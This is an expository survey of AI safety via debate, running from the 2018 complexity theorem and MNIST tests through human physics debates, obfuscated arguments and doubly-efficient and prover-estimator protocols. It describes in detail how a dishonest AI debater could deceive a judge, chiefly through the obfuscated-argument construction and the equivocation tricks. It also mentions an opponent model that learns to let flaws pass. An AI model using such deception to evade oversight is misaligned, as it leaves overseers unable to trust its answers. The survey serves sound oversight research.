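The debaters have far more work to do than the judge. Alice needs the correct count for each half, and Bob needs both counts to know which half to dispute. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps for numbers with n binary digits. When n is 200, that is about 10³⁰ steps, and a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to complete them.

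### How one line of argument can stand for a whole tree

Bob could have steered the 200-digit debate to any of 2²⁰⁰ numbers, and a complete justification of Alice's count would have to cover them all. The judge follows only one path through the tree of possible debates. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best move depends on an enormous number of possible continuations. An amateur who cannot evaluate the moves can still watch two professionals play one game, and the winner is probably the better player.

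The path carries information about the rest of the tree because Alice must state the counts for both halves before Bob picks the one that is worse for her. If either count were false, a perfect opponent would choose that half. When such an opponent still loses, the judge can conclude that Alice's original count was right without looking at the other branches.

This conclusion depends on how well Bob plays, which the judge cannot tell from the transcript. If he had disputed the range from 0 to 7 in the small example, where Alice's count of 4 was correct, she could have answered truthfully from then on and won with a false total. If Bob chose halves at random, he would catch her with probability only 1/16, and in a debate with 200 halvings the probability could be as low as 2⁻²⁰⁰. Random questions are enough in the sum-check protocol because a false polynomial is wrong at almost every point.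 In debate, the judge needs an opponent who knows which half is wrong, because a false count may be wrong in only one of them.

Following a single path also requires an unusual judging rule, under which Bob needs to refute only one of Alice's arguments, even if she gave several. In human competitive debates, by contrast, a side loses credit for leaving any argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges may find their rule unintuitive. If Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still be tempted to side with Bob.

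In theory, the judge does not have to read the whole path. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice adds a record of every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's message and checks that step. If the judge's procedure is a circuit with m logic gates, the judge reads about log₂ m + 3 bits, or 33 bits for a billion gates. The paper gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit question, however hard the problem is. But that is roughly the minimum when every bit of the question matters, and a judge with a larger circuit may have to read more.

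Halving does not work well for random processes. If each step of a simulation includes some noise, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely, and Bob has no false step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, restores the theorem, but Irving and colleagues think that practical agents probably could not learn to play the resulting game, especially when small changes have large effects. They leave open how to design a natural debate for such cases.

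### What the theorem assumes

The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that this is a useful model of AI. They argue that no physical computer, however advanced, is likely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. (A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it.) When an AI system seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, they think it has probably learned regularities in the cases that occur in nature. An AI's advantage over people would then come largely from what it has learned, which the theorem does not model.

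The debaters must also play optimally. According to *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, debate without optimal play reaches only problems whose answers a polynomial-time human could verify. Irving and colleagues knew that real systems would at best come close to optimal play. They hoped that such systems might sometimes miss an argument but would not deliberately mislead the judge, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument".

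Even if a winning strategy exists, training may not find it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, after which one starts lying again and beats the other. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who do not know how the judge decides and have to learn from the verdicts. The researchers construct cases in which debaters who try to defeat each other cannot learn to give correct answers, while debaters who cooperate can do so after a limited number of mistakes. The best strategy in a game with a known judge may therefore be a poor guide to how agents should train.

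The third assumption is that the judge has limited time but never makes an error. The theorem also lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, with one program for formulas and another for counting primes. Human judges have their own abilities and habits, and would have to follow whatever procedure the problem requires. Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that above some level of judging ability, the debaters' capacity is in practice the only limit. They did not know whether people reach that level.

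For these reasons they describe their complexity results as "analogies only" and do not expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE, but the results still gave them hope. In the theorem, H can reward correct answers to questions that it could not settle with any single explanation (assuming that NP is smaller than PSPACE). This is a counterexample to the general form of the argument that people can train an AI only on answers they can check, so that their own ability caps what they can safely teach it. In principle, then, the limit could be the power of the models and people's ability to train them, rather than the quality of human supervision.

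### A test with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with six random pixels and 48.2 percent with four.

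In the debate, both players saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The honest player had to name the correct digit and the liar a wrong one. They took turns revealing one non-black pixel each, for a total of six or four, and the judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. For each image the liar could try all nine wrong digits, and won if any of them succeeded. The honest player still won 88.9 percent of the time with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four. The judge did much better than with random pixels, even though the liar had chosen half the pixels in the debate. Irving and colleagues suggest that an image usually contains more pixels that are convincing evidence for the right digit than for a wrong one.

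The honest player's success rate fell sharply, to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four, when the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

These results are weak evidence about human judges. The players could choose pixels selectively but could not lie about them, whereas a debater in a real argument can make false statements. The players' advantage over the judge was in information, since they saw the image, while people worry that advanced AI will have an advantage in reasoning. The players also did not learn to debate. Before each move, a search program tried 10,000 continuations on the actual judge, so the test approximated optimal play and left open whether training would lead to it. The judge, a small image classifier, had no prior opinions and could not be swayed by rhetoric. *Scalable agent alignment via reward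 modeling* (2018) called the experiments promising, but asked whether lying is still harder than telling the truth when statements are not easy to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

Irving and colleagues also built a website on which people could play a similar game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it in words before a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal only one pixel per debate, but the threat of doing so can settle a point. If Alice describes a pixel's colour and Bob knows that she is lying, he can reveal it and win, so if he does not, he effectively concedes the point. In informal games at OpenAI the honest player tended to win, and the players usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, because inventing a detailed lie is hard work. Irving and colleagues did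 not run a formal experiment, and acknowledged that someone could accept debate for cats and dogs and still doubt it for moral questions. Researchers have since tested debate with language models, and Li and colleagues read the results as some evidence that it helps certain limited AI judges to check other models' answers.

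## 2020 to 2023: debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theorem assumes perfect play, which no person or AI system can manage in a debate about an arbitrary question. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI began holding debates between people to learn whether judges could get correct answers from debaters who knew much more than they did. The team fixed most of the weaknesses it found, but it had no remedy for false arguments so large that an honest opponent has no practical way to find the mistake.

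### Debates about physics

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the experiments, in which two people who understood a physics problem stood in for highly capable AI systems. One defended the right answer and had to be honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed little mathematics. One was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

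At first the debaters took turns writing short passages of free text. These debates did not work reliably, even when able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could usually avoid committing to a definite position. For example, when an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice's density varied, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Some dishonest debaters split the problem up in a misleading way and then made only true statements about the parts. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

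Closer reading would not have solved this, because a judge who knows less than the debaters cannot tell which alleged mistake to pursue. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes gives the example of a layperson listening to two physicists who each say that the other has made a mistake. The layperson can't tell which mistake is real, but the physicists can. The team therefore divided the debate into rounds and let the debaters choose what to pursue. Each debater supports an answer with a few short claims and objects to some of the opponent's, and the next round deals with one disputed claim. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last round. In a later version, debaters lose a small part of their score each time they choose where to go next. A debater who knows of a real mistake will reach it and regain the lost points, but one who is bluffing will keep losing points and find nothing.

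### Cross-examination

The new format made another trick easier, in which a dishonest debater uses a phrase in two senses and settles on one only after the opponent has picked a claim to attack.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that three of them are no larger than 5 and that two are "between 5 and 10". If "between" excludes 5, her second count is wrong, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If it includes 5, both counts are right, but together they include 5 twice, so they don't support her total. Alice will want "between" to exclude 5 if Bob attacks the total, and to include it if he attacks the second count.

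In the physics debates, the ambiguous phrase was "the iceberg", which could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air trapped in it. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but whether the water spills over depends on the displacement of the ice and air together, which does not increase. Bob could have explained this to a judge with enough time, but the rules limited him to 250 characters.

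Under cross-examination, the organizers save a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of anything that happened afterward. If Bob asks a copy of Alice whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the copy cannot tell which of her claims he plans to attack. Bob attacks the count if her copies always say no and the total if they always say yes. If their answers vary, he asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction. Bob can plan for this because he and Alice are copies of the same model, so he can predict her answers.

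Alice therefore has to settle the details of her argument at the start, as if she had written them all down. Barnes told Filan that the team had first thought of making debaters write out every claim they might need, but there would have been far too many. The idea of questioning an earlier copy came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss. For debaters with unlimited computing power, the rule also extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP.

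The team couldn't save copies of human debaters, so it devised substitutes. In one, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the question. When the debaters are AI systems, the rule rewards each one for being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, while staying consistent with its other copies. Barnes and colleagues thought that such a game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

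### A flaw that neither side can find

The most persistent problem came up when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure in a fluid to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes could not find the faulty step, but was fairly sure the conclusion was wrong, because without friction such a difference would allow a perpetual motion machine.

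In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano called such cases obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are flawed. Only a few of the argument's many steps are flawed, so a random search will probably miss them.

Their recipe for making one can be followed exactly in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, then F is true. An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is false, only her first claim is false, and if A is true, only her second claim is false. Neither debater knows which claim is the false one.

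When Bob asks her to justify these claims, Alice repeats the trick with two more statements that nobody can settle, B and C. Write E for her second claim, "if A, then F". She now rests her case on four claims, and in every possible situation exactly one of them is false:

| The facts, unknown to both debaters | The one false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | If B, then A |
| A is false, B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |
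| A is true, C is true | If C, then E |
| A is true, C is false | If (if C, then E), then E |

Each situation has a probability of 1/4, and each further round doubles the number of claims. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true. Bob knows that F is false, so he knows that one of the claims is false, but he can't settle the statements he would need to settle to find it. The claim he picks for the judge to inspect has only a 1/1,024 probability of being false, so Alice wins about 99.9 percent of such debates. Even if the judge inspected 100 different claims, Bob's chance of winning would be below 10 percent. After twenty rounds there are more than a million claims.

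A perfect debater would always pick out the false claim, so Alice's argument does not contradict the 2018 theorem. But she can build it easily, while Bob may need an astronomical amount of computing power to refute it.

A dishonest debater can use a similar method on the prime counts from the previous section. Suppose that both debaters know the exact number of primes in some huge range but can only estimate the numbers in smaller parts of it. Alice claims a total 1,000 too high. She estimates the count for each half and adds about 500 to each. Bob's estimates are too rough to expose her, so he picks a half at random, and she divides the remaining excess again. After ten halvings, the excess is about 1. By the time they reach a range small enough for an exact count, her figure is probably correct.

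### Why the judge cannot distrust every long argument

A judge who guarded against obfuscation by rejecting any argument too long to check in full would also reject many honest arguments. In one honest argument about icebergs, Barnes and Christiano wrote out more than 20 claims and reached the end of only one branch. If long arguments lost by default, a dishonest opponent could defeat any long honest argument by insisting that it contains a mistake that is too hard to find.

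The two situations look almost the same to the judge. In both, one debater presents a complicated argument and the other says it probably contains a flaw but cannot point to one. Spot checks barely help. Suppose half of all 1,024-step arguments are sound and the other half have a single flaw. If a judge checks 100 steps at random and finds no flaw, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

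Sometimes Bob can explain why an argument is suspicious. RSA-2048 is a published number of 2,048 binary digits, the product of two very large primes that only its makers are supposed to know. Bob says that it is composite and offers a fast primality test, with a proof that the test works. Alice says that it is prime, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of her claims about factors is false, but if Bob could tell which for every X, he could factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in a proof about a primality test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The judge could then count the failure to find such a mistake as evidence for Bob, whereas the failure to find a factor would not support Alice.

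They found no such sign in physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. An expert may sense that an argument is odd, but that sense comes from solving many problems and is hard to pass on to a judge who has not solved them. Barnes told Filan that a mechanics argument might look suspicious to someone who knows that arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that she would have had no idea what to expect in quantum physics.

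The experimental evidence that dishonest debaters can do this in general is only suggestive. The researchers wrote the arguments themselves and judged by inspection that the flaws were hard to find. Barnes told Filan that the experiments had not robustly demonstrated the problem and that others need not be convinced, but was still pessimistic. The logical construction is stronger evidence. It shows that obfuscated arguments exist wherever a debater can find enough relevant statements that neither side can settle, but not how often real questions involve such statements.

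Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only what that debater has the resources to verify. For debaters limited to polynomial time, this reduces the reach of debate from PSPACE to a class called MA, which is like NP except that the verifier may toss coins and occasionally make a mistake. The second debater then adds little to what a written explanation could already certify. An exception would be an argument whose conclusion holds unless the argument has many flaws, because a random check would then have a fair chance of finding one. Later work on stable decompositions takes up this idea. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to reproduce the answer that full human checking would give.

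### Doubly-efficient debate

One way to avoid obfuscation is to forbid arguments that are too large to write down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows what debate can guarantee under this restriction. "Doubly-efficient" refers to the goal of a protocol that is efficient for both the honest debater and the judge.

Their motivating example is an AI system that drafts contracts. Companies and governments have lost millions of dollars through misplaced commas, so every passage matters, but it would be far too expensive to have an expert read a whole contract each time the system needs feedback. The researchers describe a task like this as a procedure M with T steps. Some steps are mechanical, and others ask for a human judgment, which they model as an oracle. In the simplest version the same question always gets the same answer. The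 protocol has three stages:

1. Alice writes out all T steps of M, including a prediction of each human answer.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and checks it, asking a person at most one question.

If the step is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise the judge accepts Alice's result.

The proof is short. If Alice's result is correct, she can write out the true record, and no step in it will fail. If her result is wrong, her record must differ from the true one somewhere. Bob carries out M himself and finds the first difference. Every entry before it is correct, so the entry there does not follow from the earlier ones, and the judge will see that it is wrong.

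A person supervising the whole procedure might have to answer up to T questions, but in the debate one answer is enough, however large T is. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, where the logarithm comes from keeping track of the position in the record. For a million steps the logarithm is about 20, so the honest debater does only moderately more work than the task itself requires. The guarantee holds even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. For procedures of this kind, the result proves what Irving and colleagues had hoped in 2018, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

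Alice cannot obfuscate in this protocol because she has to write every step in a form that a person could judge and Bob could check. Bob was stuck in the logical example because he could not settle A, B or C, but here he can go through all 1,024 entries himself before choosing one.

The old halving game also works for debaters with limited computing power if the computation is short enough for them to run. But its judge has to read the contents of the memory at every midpoint, which takes longer when the computation uses a lot of memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this by letting the judge read only selected parts of Alice's record.

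The same method works when Alice has to find a solution instead of following instructions. She writes the solution down first, and M becomes the procedure for checking it. Bob does not need to know how she found it. The stated amount of computation covers only the checking, so the theorem does not guarantee that a debater with limited time could find a solution.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate relies on two equally able AI models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Equal ability matters less in this protocol, since an honest debater who can carry out the T steps will beat even a much stronger liar. But the objection about truthfulness still holds, because the plan after training is to trust Alice's output without asking a human unless Bob reports a flaw. If Bob misses a flaw or has learned to let it pass, users will receive a wrong answer.

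### When human answers vary

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore give a second protocol, in which each human judgment is a random draw with some probability of being yes.

In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and asks for a review of existing studies that leaves out any with clear flaws. Alice estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study. To turn this estimate into a definite answer, separate copies of Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, so that neither can adapt to the other. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Since 0.3 is below 3/4, they record the study as flawed. Neither debater can steer the result if the other's number is truly random. If Bob thinks 3/4 is wrong, he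 stops the process, and the judge asks many people whether they see a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 3/4.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up. Suppose a procedure approves a contract only if 1,000 separate judgments all come out as yes. The contract always passes if each judgment is certain to be yes, but only about 37 percent of the time if each is yes with a probability of 0.999. Alice could change the outcome by misstating every probability by 0.001, and the judge would need very many human answers to notice an error that small.

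The protocol therefore requires a Lipschitz condition, which limits how strongly the result may depend on the human answers. Let O be the way people really answer, and O′ any other way they might. M is K-Lipschitz if, for every input x,

|P[M with O says yes] − P[M with O′ says yes]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a yes to any one question).

In the contract example, a difference of 0.001 changes the outcome by 0.63, so K has to be above 630. If the procedure instead needs only a majority of the 1,000 judgments to be yes, and each is yes with a probability of 0.8, these probabilities would have to fall by about 0.3 before the outcome changed much, so K is only about 3.

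The number of human answers that the judge needs is proportional to K² and does not depend on T. The honest debater's work is proportional to K²T log T. The verdict is correct with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the protocol makes errors rarer. Asking people about every step in one run of the procedure would take at most T answers, so the protocol saves human effort on long tasks only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. It therefore doesn't save effort on long runs of procedures like the strict contract check, where K grows about as fast as T.

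Even a number that does not grow with T can be impractically large. In the published protocol, the judge collects 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 answers to the disputed question, which is about 20 million when K = 1. The simpler version needs only a single question. The constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a more careful analysis could probably reduce them a great deal.

### Computations too long to write out

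Doubly-efficient debate handles any task that people could check by reading the complete record if they had time. It saves human effort, but it can establish only what extensive human checking could. Li and colleagues therefore describe it as solving a more limited class of problems than the original proposal aimed at.

For many tasks, a complete record may be too long for the honest debater to produce. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes software. To use the protocol, the system would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the original form of debate, it would have to explain only the parts its opponent questioned.

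An AI system may also rely on rules of thumb that it has learned from data. It may use a rule because the rule worked throughout training, and a full justification would have to go back over the training data. Barnes pointed out to Filan that the debaters will not remember the training results in detail. In such a case the system can answer quickly, but T is so large that a guarantee of T log T steps is useless.

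Alice can write much less if she gives a shorter record, whose steps make sense to an AI but not to a person, and expands only the step that Bob disputes. If the short record has a million steps and each expands into another million, she writes two million steps instead of a trillion. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that this makes obfuscation possible again. Alice can falsely argue that a number like RSA-2048 is prime by dividing the possible factors into a million ranges and stating that each contains none. At most two of these statements are false, and Bob cannot tell which ones to dispute without searching every range.

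The same post describes a possible defence, in which Bob shows that Alice is only pretending to know. He picks two large primes, multiplies them and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If the copy says there is no factor in a range that contains one, he can prove it wrong. But the copy could reply that it does not know. That would count against Alice only if the judge had reason to think that the two problems were equally hard. The researchers did not know how to express such a condition in a useful form. The defence also requires Bob to create problems together with their solutions. He can do this for factoring, but there is no practical way to do it for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse.

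## 2025 and 2026: arguments that survive small errors

A debater may know that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is false but be unable to find the mistake. In June 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, in which that debater, Bob, only has to say how likely each step is to be true, rather than find the false one.

### How prover-estimator debate works

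Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a round in four steps:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks the current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each sub-claim is true. His estimate for one sub-claim may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
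4. That sub-claim becomes the current claim for the next round.

The scoring depends on whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other. Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 30 percent, and Alice says this is too low. She then breaks the claim into sub-claims, and his estimates for those imply that the claim is 80 percent likely. Alice gains an amount proportional to the 50-point gap. If she had said 30 percent was too high, she would have lost the same amount. In the last round, a person judges the claim directly, and that verdict replaces Bob's new estimates. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes grow by a fixed factor each round. Before the first round, Alice also has a chance of winning a small reward, and that chance equals the probability Bob gives her original answer.

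The argument with four claims from the previous section shows how this protects Bob. Both debaters know that exactly one of the four claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, and Bob says so. Each claim then has a 3/4 probability of being true, while the conclusion, which needs all four, has a probability of 0. Alice gets no reward for her original answer, and she has no good way to attack the estimates. If she says that 3/4 is too low for one of the claims, she gains 1/4 in three cases out of four and loses 3/4 in the other, which averages to zero. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program with all its logic in one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are.

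In other cases Alice may have some idea where her mistakes are. The general proof shows that for any strategy she uses, Bob has estimates that she cannot tell apart from the truth, so her guesses about the direction of his errors are no better than chance. To build these estimates, the proof starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice could exploit a pattern in the errors, it moves the estimates a little closer to the truth on that pattern. After a limited number of corrections, no exploitable pattern is left. Bob's resulting strategy takes only moderately more computation than Alice's.

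But every correction uses the true answers, which Bob does not have, so he could not carry out this procedure himself. The proof shows that a good strategy exists, but training would still have to find it. The procedure takes exponential time, and in *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it suspects this is unavoidable. The computation Bob's strategy requires also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims, so the theorem allows only a fixed number per round.

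The debaters must also know roughly the same things. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not, Irving replied that the theorem treats them as similar models with the same rules of thumb. A much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

### Why honest arguments have to be stable

The kind of estimate that protects an honest Bob can also help a dishonest one. Suppose Alice's claim is true and rests on 100 sub-claims, all true and all necessary. Bob says that exactly one of the 100 is false, and that each is equally likely to be false. He can then consistently give the claim a probability of 0 and each sub-claim a probability of 99 percent. Alice knows that every sub-claim is true, but whichever one she picks, Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. He is penalized only for that small error, even though his estimate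 for the claim itself is off by 100 points.

Raising the stakes in later rounds only partly makes up for this. If Bob can shrink his error a hundredfold in each round, the stakes must also grow about a hundredfold each round, or he will gain by lying. After a few rounds, the reward for a correct answer would be negligible next to the final stakes, and the model would have very little to learn from in training.

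The protocol therefore works for honest debaters only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates for the sub-claims cause only small errors in the conclusion. Suppose Alice's claim holds if a majority of 99 sub-claims are true, and all of them are. Bob again gives each a probability of 99 percent, so the expected number of false sub-claims is 0.99. The claim fails only if at least 50 are false, and the probability of that cannot exceed 0.99/50, or about 2 percent, however the sub-claims are correlated. If Bob gives the claim a probability of 0, his estimates are inconsistent by at least 98 points, and Alice can collect.

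Without a stable argument, a lying Alice still gains almost nothing, but an honest Alice may gain nothing either. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore call stability a requirement for usefulness, not safety. Developers could also tell from a low average reward for Alice that training had failed.

The theorem implies that Alice answers most questions correctly at equilibrium if stable arguments exist and she knows the answers to all her own sub-claims. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob chooses the best reply to it. If her arguments are stable against errors of size ε in Bob's estimates, she answers less than a fraction 4ε of the questions incorrectly, which is less than 4 percent when ε is one percentage point. This bound is an average over questions, and the judge cannot tell which answers are wrong.

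### Where stable arguments could come from

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable version of an argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each of the human judgments it rests on. Their construction uses majority votes, which John von Neumann had used to design reliable machines from unreliable parts. If each piece of evidence is right 90 percent of the time, the majority of three independent pieces is right 97 percent of the time, and the majority of five 99 percent. But if all five pieces come from the same flawed survey, the majority is no more reliable than the survey.

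The judge therefore needs a reason to believe that the evidence is independent, and the protocol does not supply one. An AI system could present many pieces of evidence that look separate but have a common source. AISI lists this as an open problem and asks whether debate could settle questions about independence.

Another difficulty is that most real arguments probably contain at least one unstable step. For example, Alice may have to interpret a vague question before she presents any evidence, and if she interprets it wrongly, all the evidence that follows is worthless. The theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, already knows the right answer at such steps, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. AISI hopes to prove that a weaker kind of stability is enough to rule out deliberate mistakes, which should do more damage than accidental ones.

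The requirement that Alice knows the answers to her sub-claims also matters. Irving points out that without it, one could make almost any problem stable by rewriting it as a polynomial, as in the sum-check protocol. The polynomial's values at other points would provide plenty of extra evidence, but Alice usually couldn't compute them.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who helped identify obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She admired the technical work but wrote that it should not be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts. She also found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

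Barnes had always seen the problem as one of completeness, because a judge who distrusts every long and fragile argument also rejects honest ones. Prover-estimator debate does not fix this because, by her reading, its definition of stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments.

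Barnes thought the problem of obfuscated arguments might still prove manageable. One reason is that it may seldom come up. Perhaps debaters cannot easily construct such arguments for arbitrary claims, or whatever they know usually has a short and stable argument. She thought exceptions to the second possibility were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations, but allowed that they might be rare. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

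She also hoped for a protocol that could recognize when the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one. In the RSA-2048 example, their grasp of the mathematical concepts would let them find any flaw in the proof about a primality test, but not in the claims about factors. A protocol that could distinguish these cases would let judges trust some long and unstable arguments.

Irving agreed with her comment, and the post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, was less sure that she was right to play down the result. He suggested that it might not be news to her because she already knew that only completeness was at stake, but he thought it should change the views of most other people who knew about obfuscated arguments. They seem to disagree mostly about what counts as solving the problem. The theorem answers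 the worry that liars can win by obfuscating when the debaters are similar, but it does not help a judge trust an honest argument with a thousand necessary steps.

How often stable arguments exist is an empirical question. Pfau suggested asking debaters whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when only they can see the book. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural or usual. Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like in that case. Irving thought the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a test of whether they reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

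### Letting Bob reject fragile arguments

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob chooses which sub-claim to examine, as in the 2018 game, but he can choose at random. He can also win immediately by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Their example is an AI agent doing a social science research project. The agent claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone accepts that it is if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Each paper gives one sub-claim, and majority vote is the aggregator, the rule that turns answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the original claim.

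Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If she is wrong that a majority do, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding a false claim is at least 17/66, slightly more than 1/4. If Alice always says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption, this minimum approaches 1/4 as the number of papers grows, because she must be wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers. If she instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support it, one false claim is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it is only 1/50.

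Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, extends this calculation to any aggregator. Call a set of answers a sensitive block if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Give each answer i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition:

ρ = the minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, where the sum of tᵢ over B is at least 1 for every sensitive block B.

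When Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her, each sensitive block contains at least 17 of those 66. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers is therefore enough, and ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. If the number of papers grows and two thirds still support her, ρ approaches 4. When she says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = 50.

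| Alice's argument, with 99 sub-claims | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false answer if her conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|
| A majority is needed, and she says all 99 are true | 1.98 | at least 51% |
| A majority is needed, and she says 66 are true | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| A majority is needed, and she says 50 are true | 50 | at least 2% |
| All 99 are needed, and she says all are true | 99 | at least 1% |
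| All 99 are needed, and she says the claim fails because one is false | 1 | 100% |

The last two rows use the same aggregator but have very different values of ρ. An argument that needs every step is fragile when Alice defends it, while a refutation that names one false step is as stable as an argument can be. This is the form of proofs, strict contract checks, and moral rules that a single breach violates. However, Alice can use the stable refutation only if she knows which step is false, and obfuscation hides the false step.

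The protocol sets a limit on ρ in advance. In each round:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into sub-claims and answers all of them. Her answers must lead to the conclusion that she is defending.
2. Bob calculates ρ. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws a sub-claim at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights, and the debate continues with Alice's answer to it.

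After d rounds, a person judges the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer agrees with the verdict.

The proof that Bob catches lies is short. If Alice's conclusion is false, some of her answers must be false. Correcting all of those would also correct the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block with weight at least 1. The total weight of her answers is at most ρ, so Bob picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice is then defending another false claim, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. Over the whole debate, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

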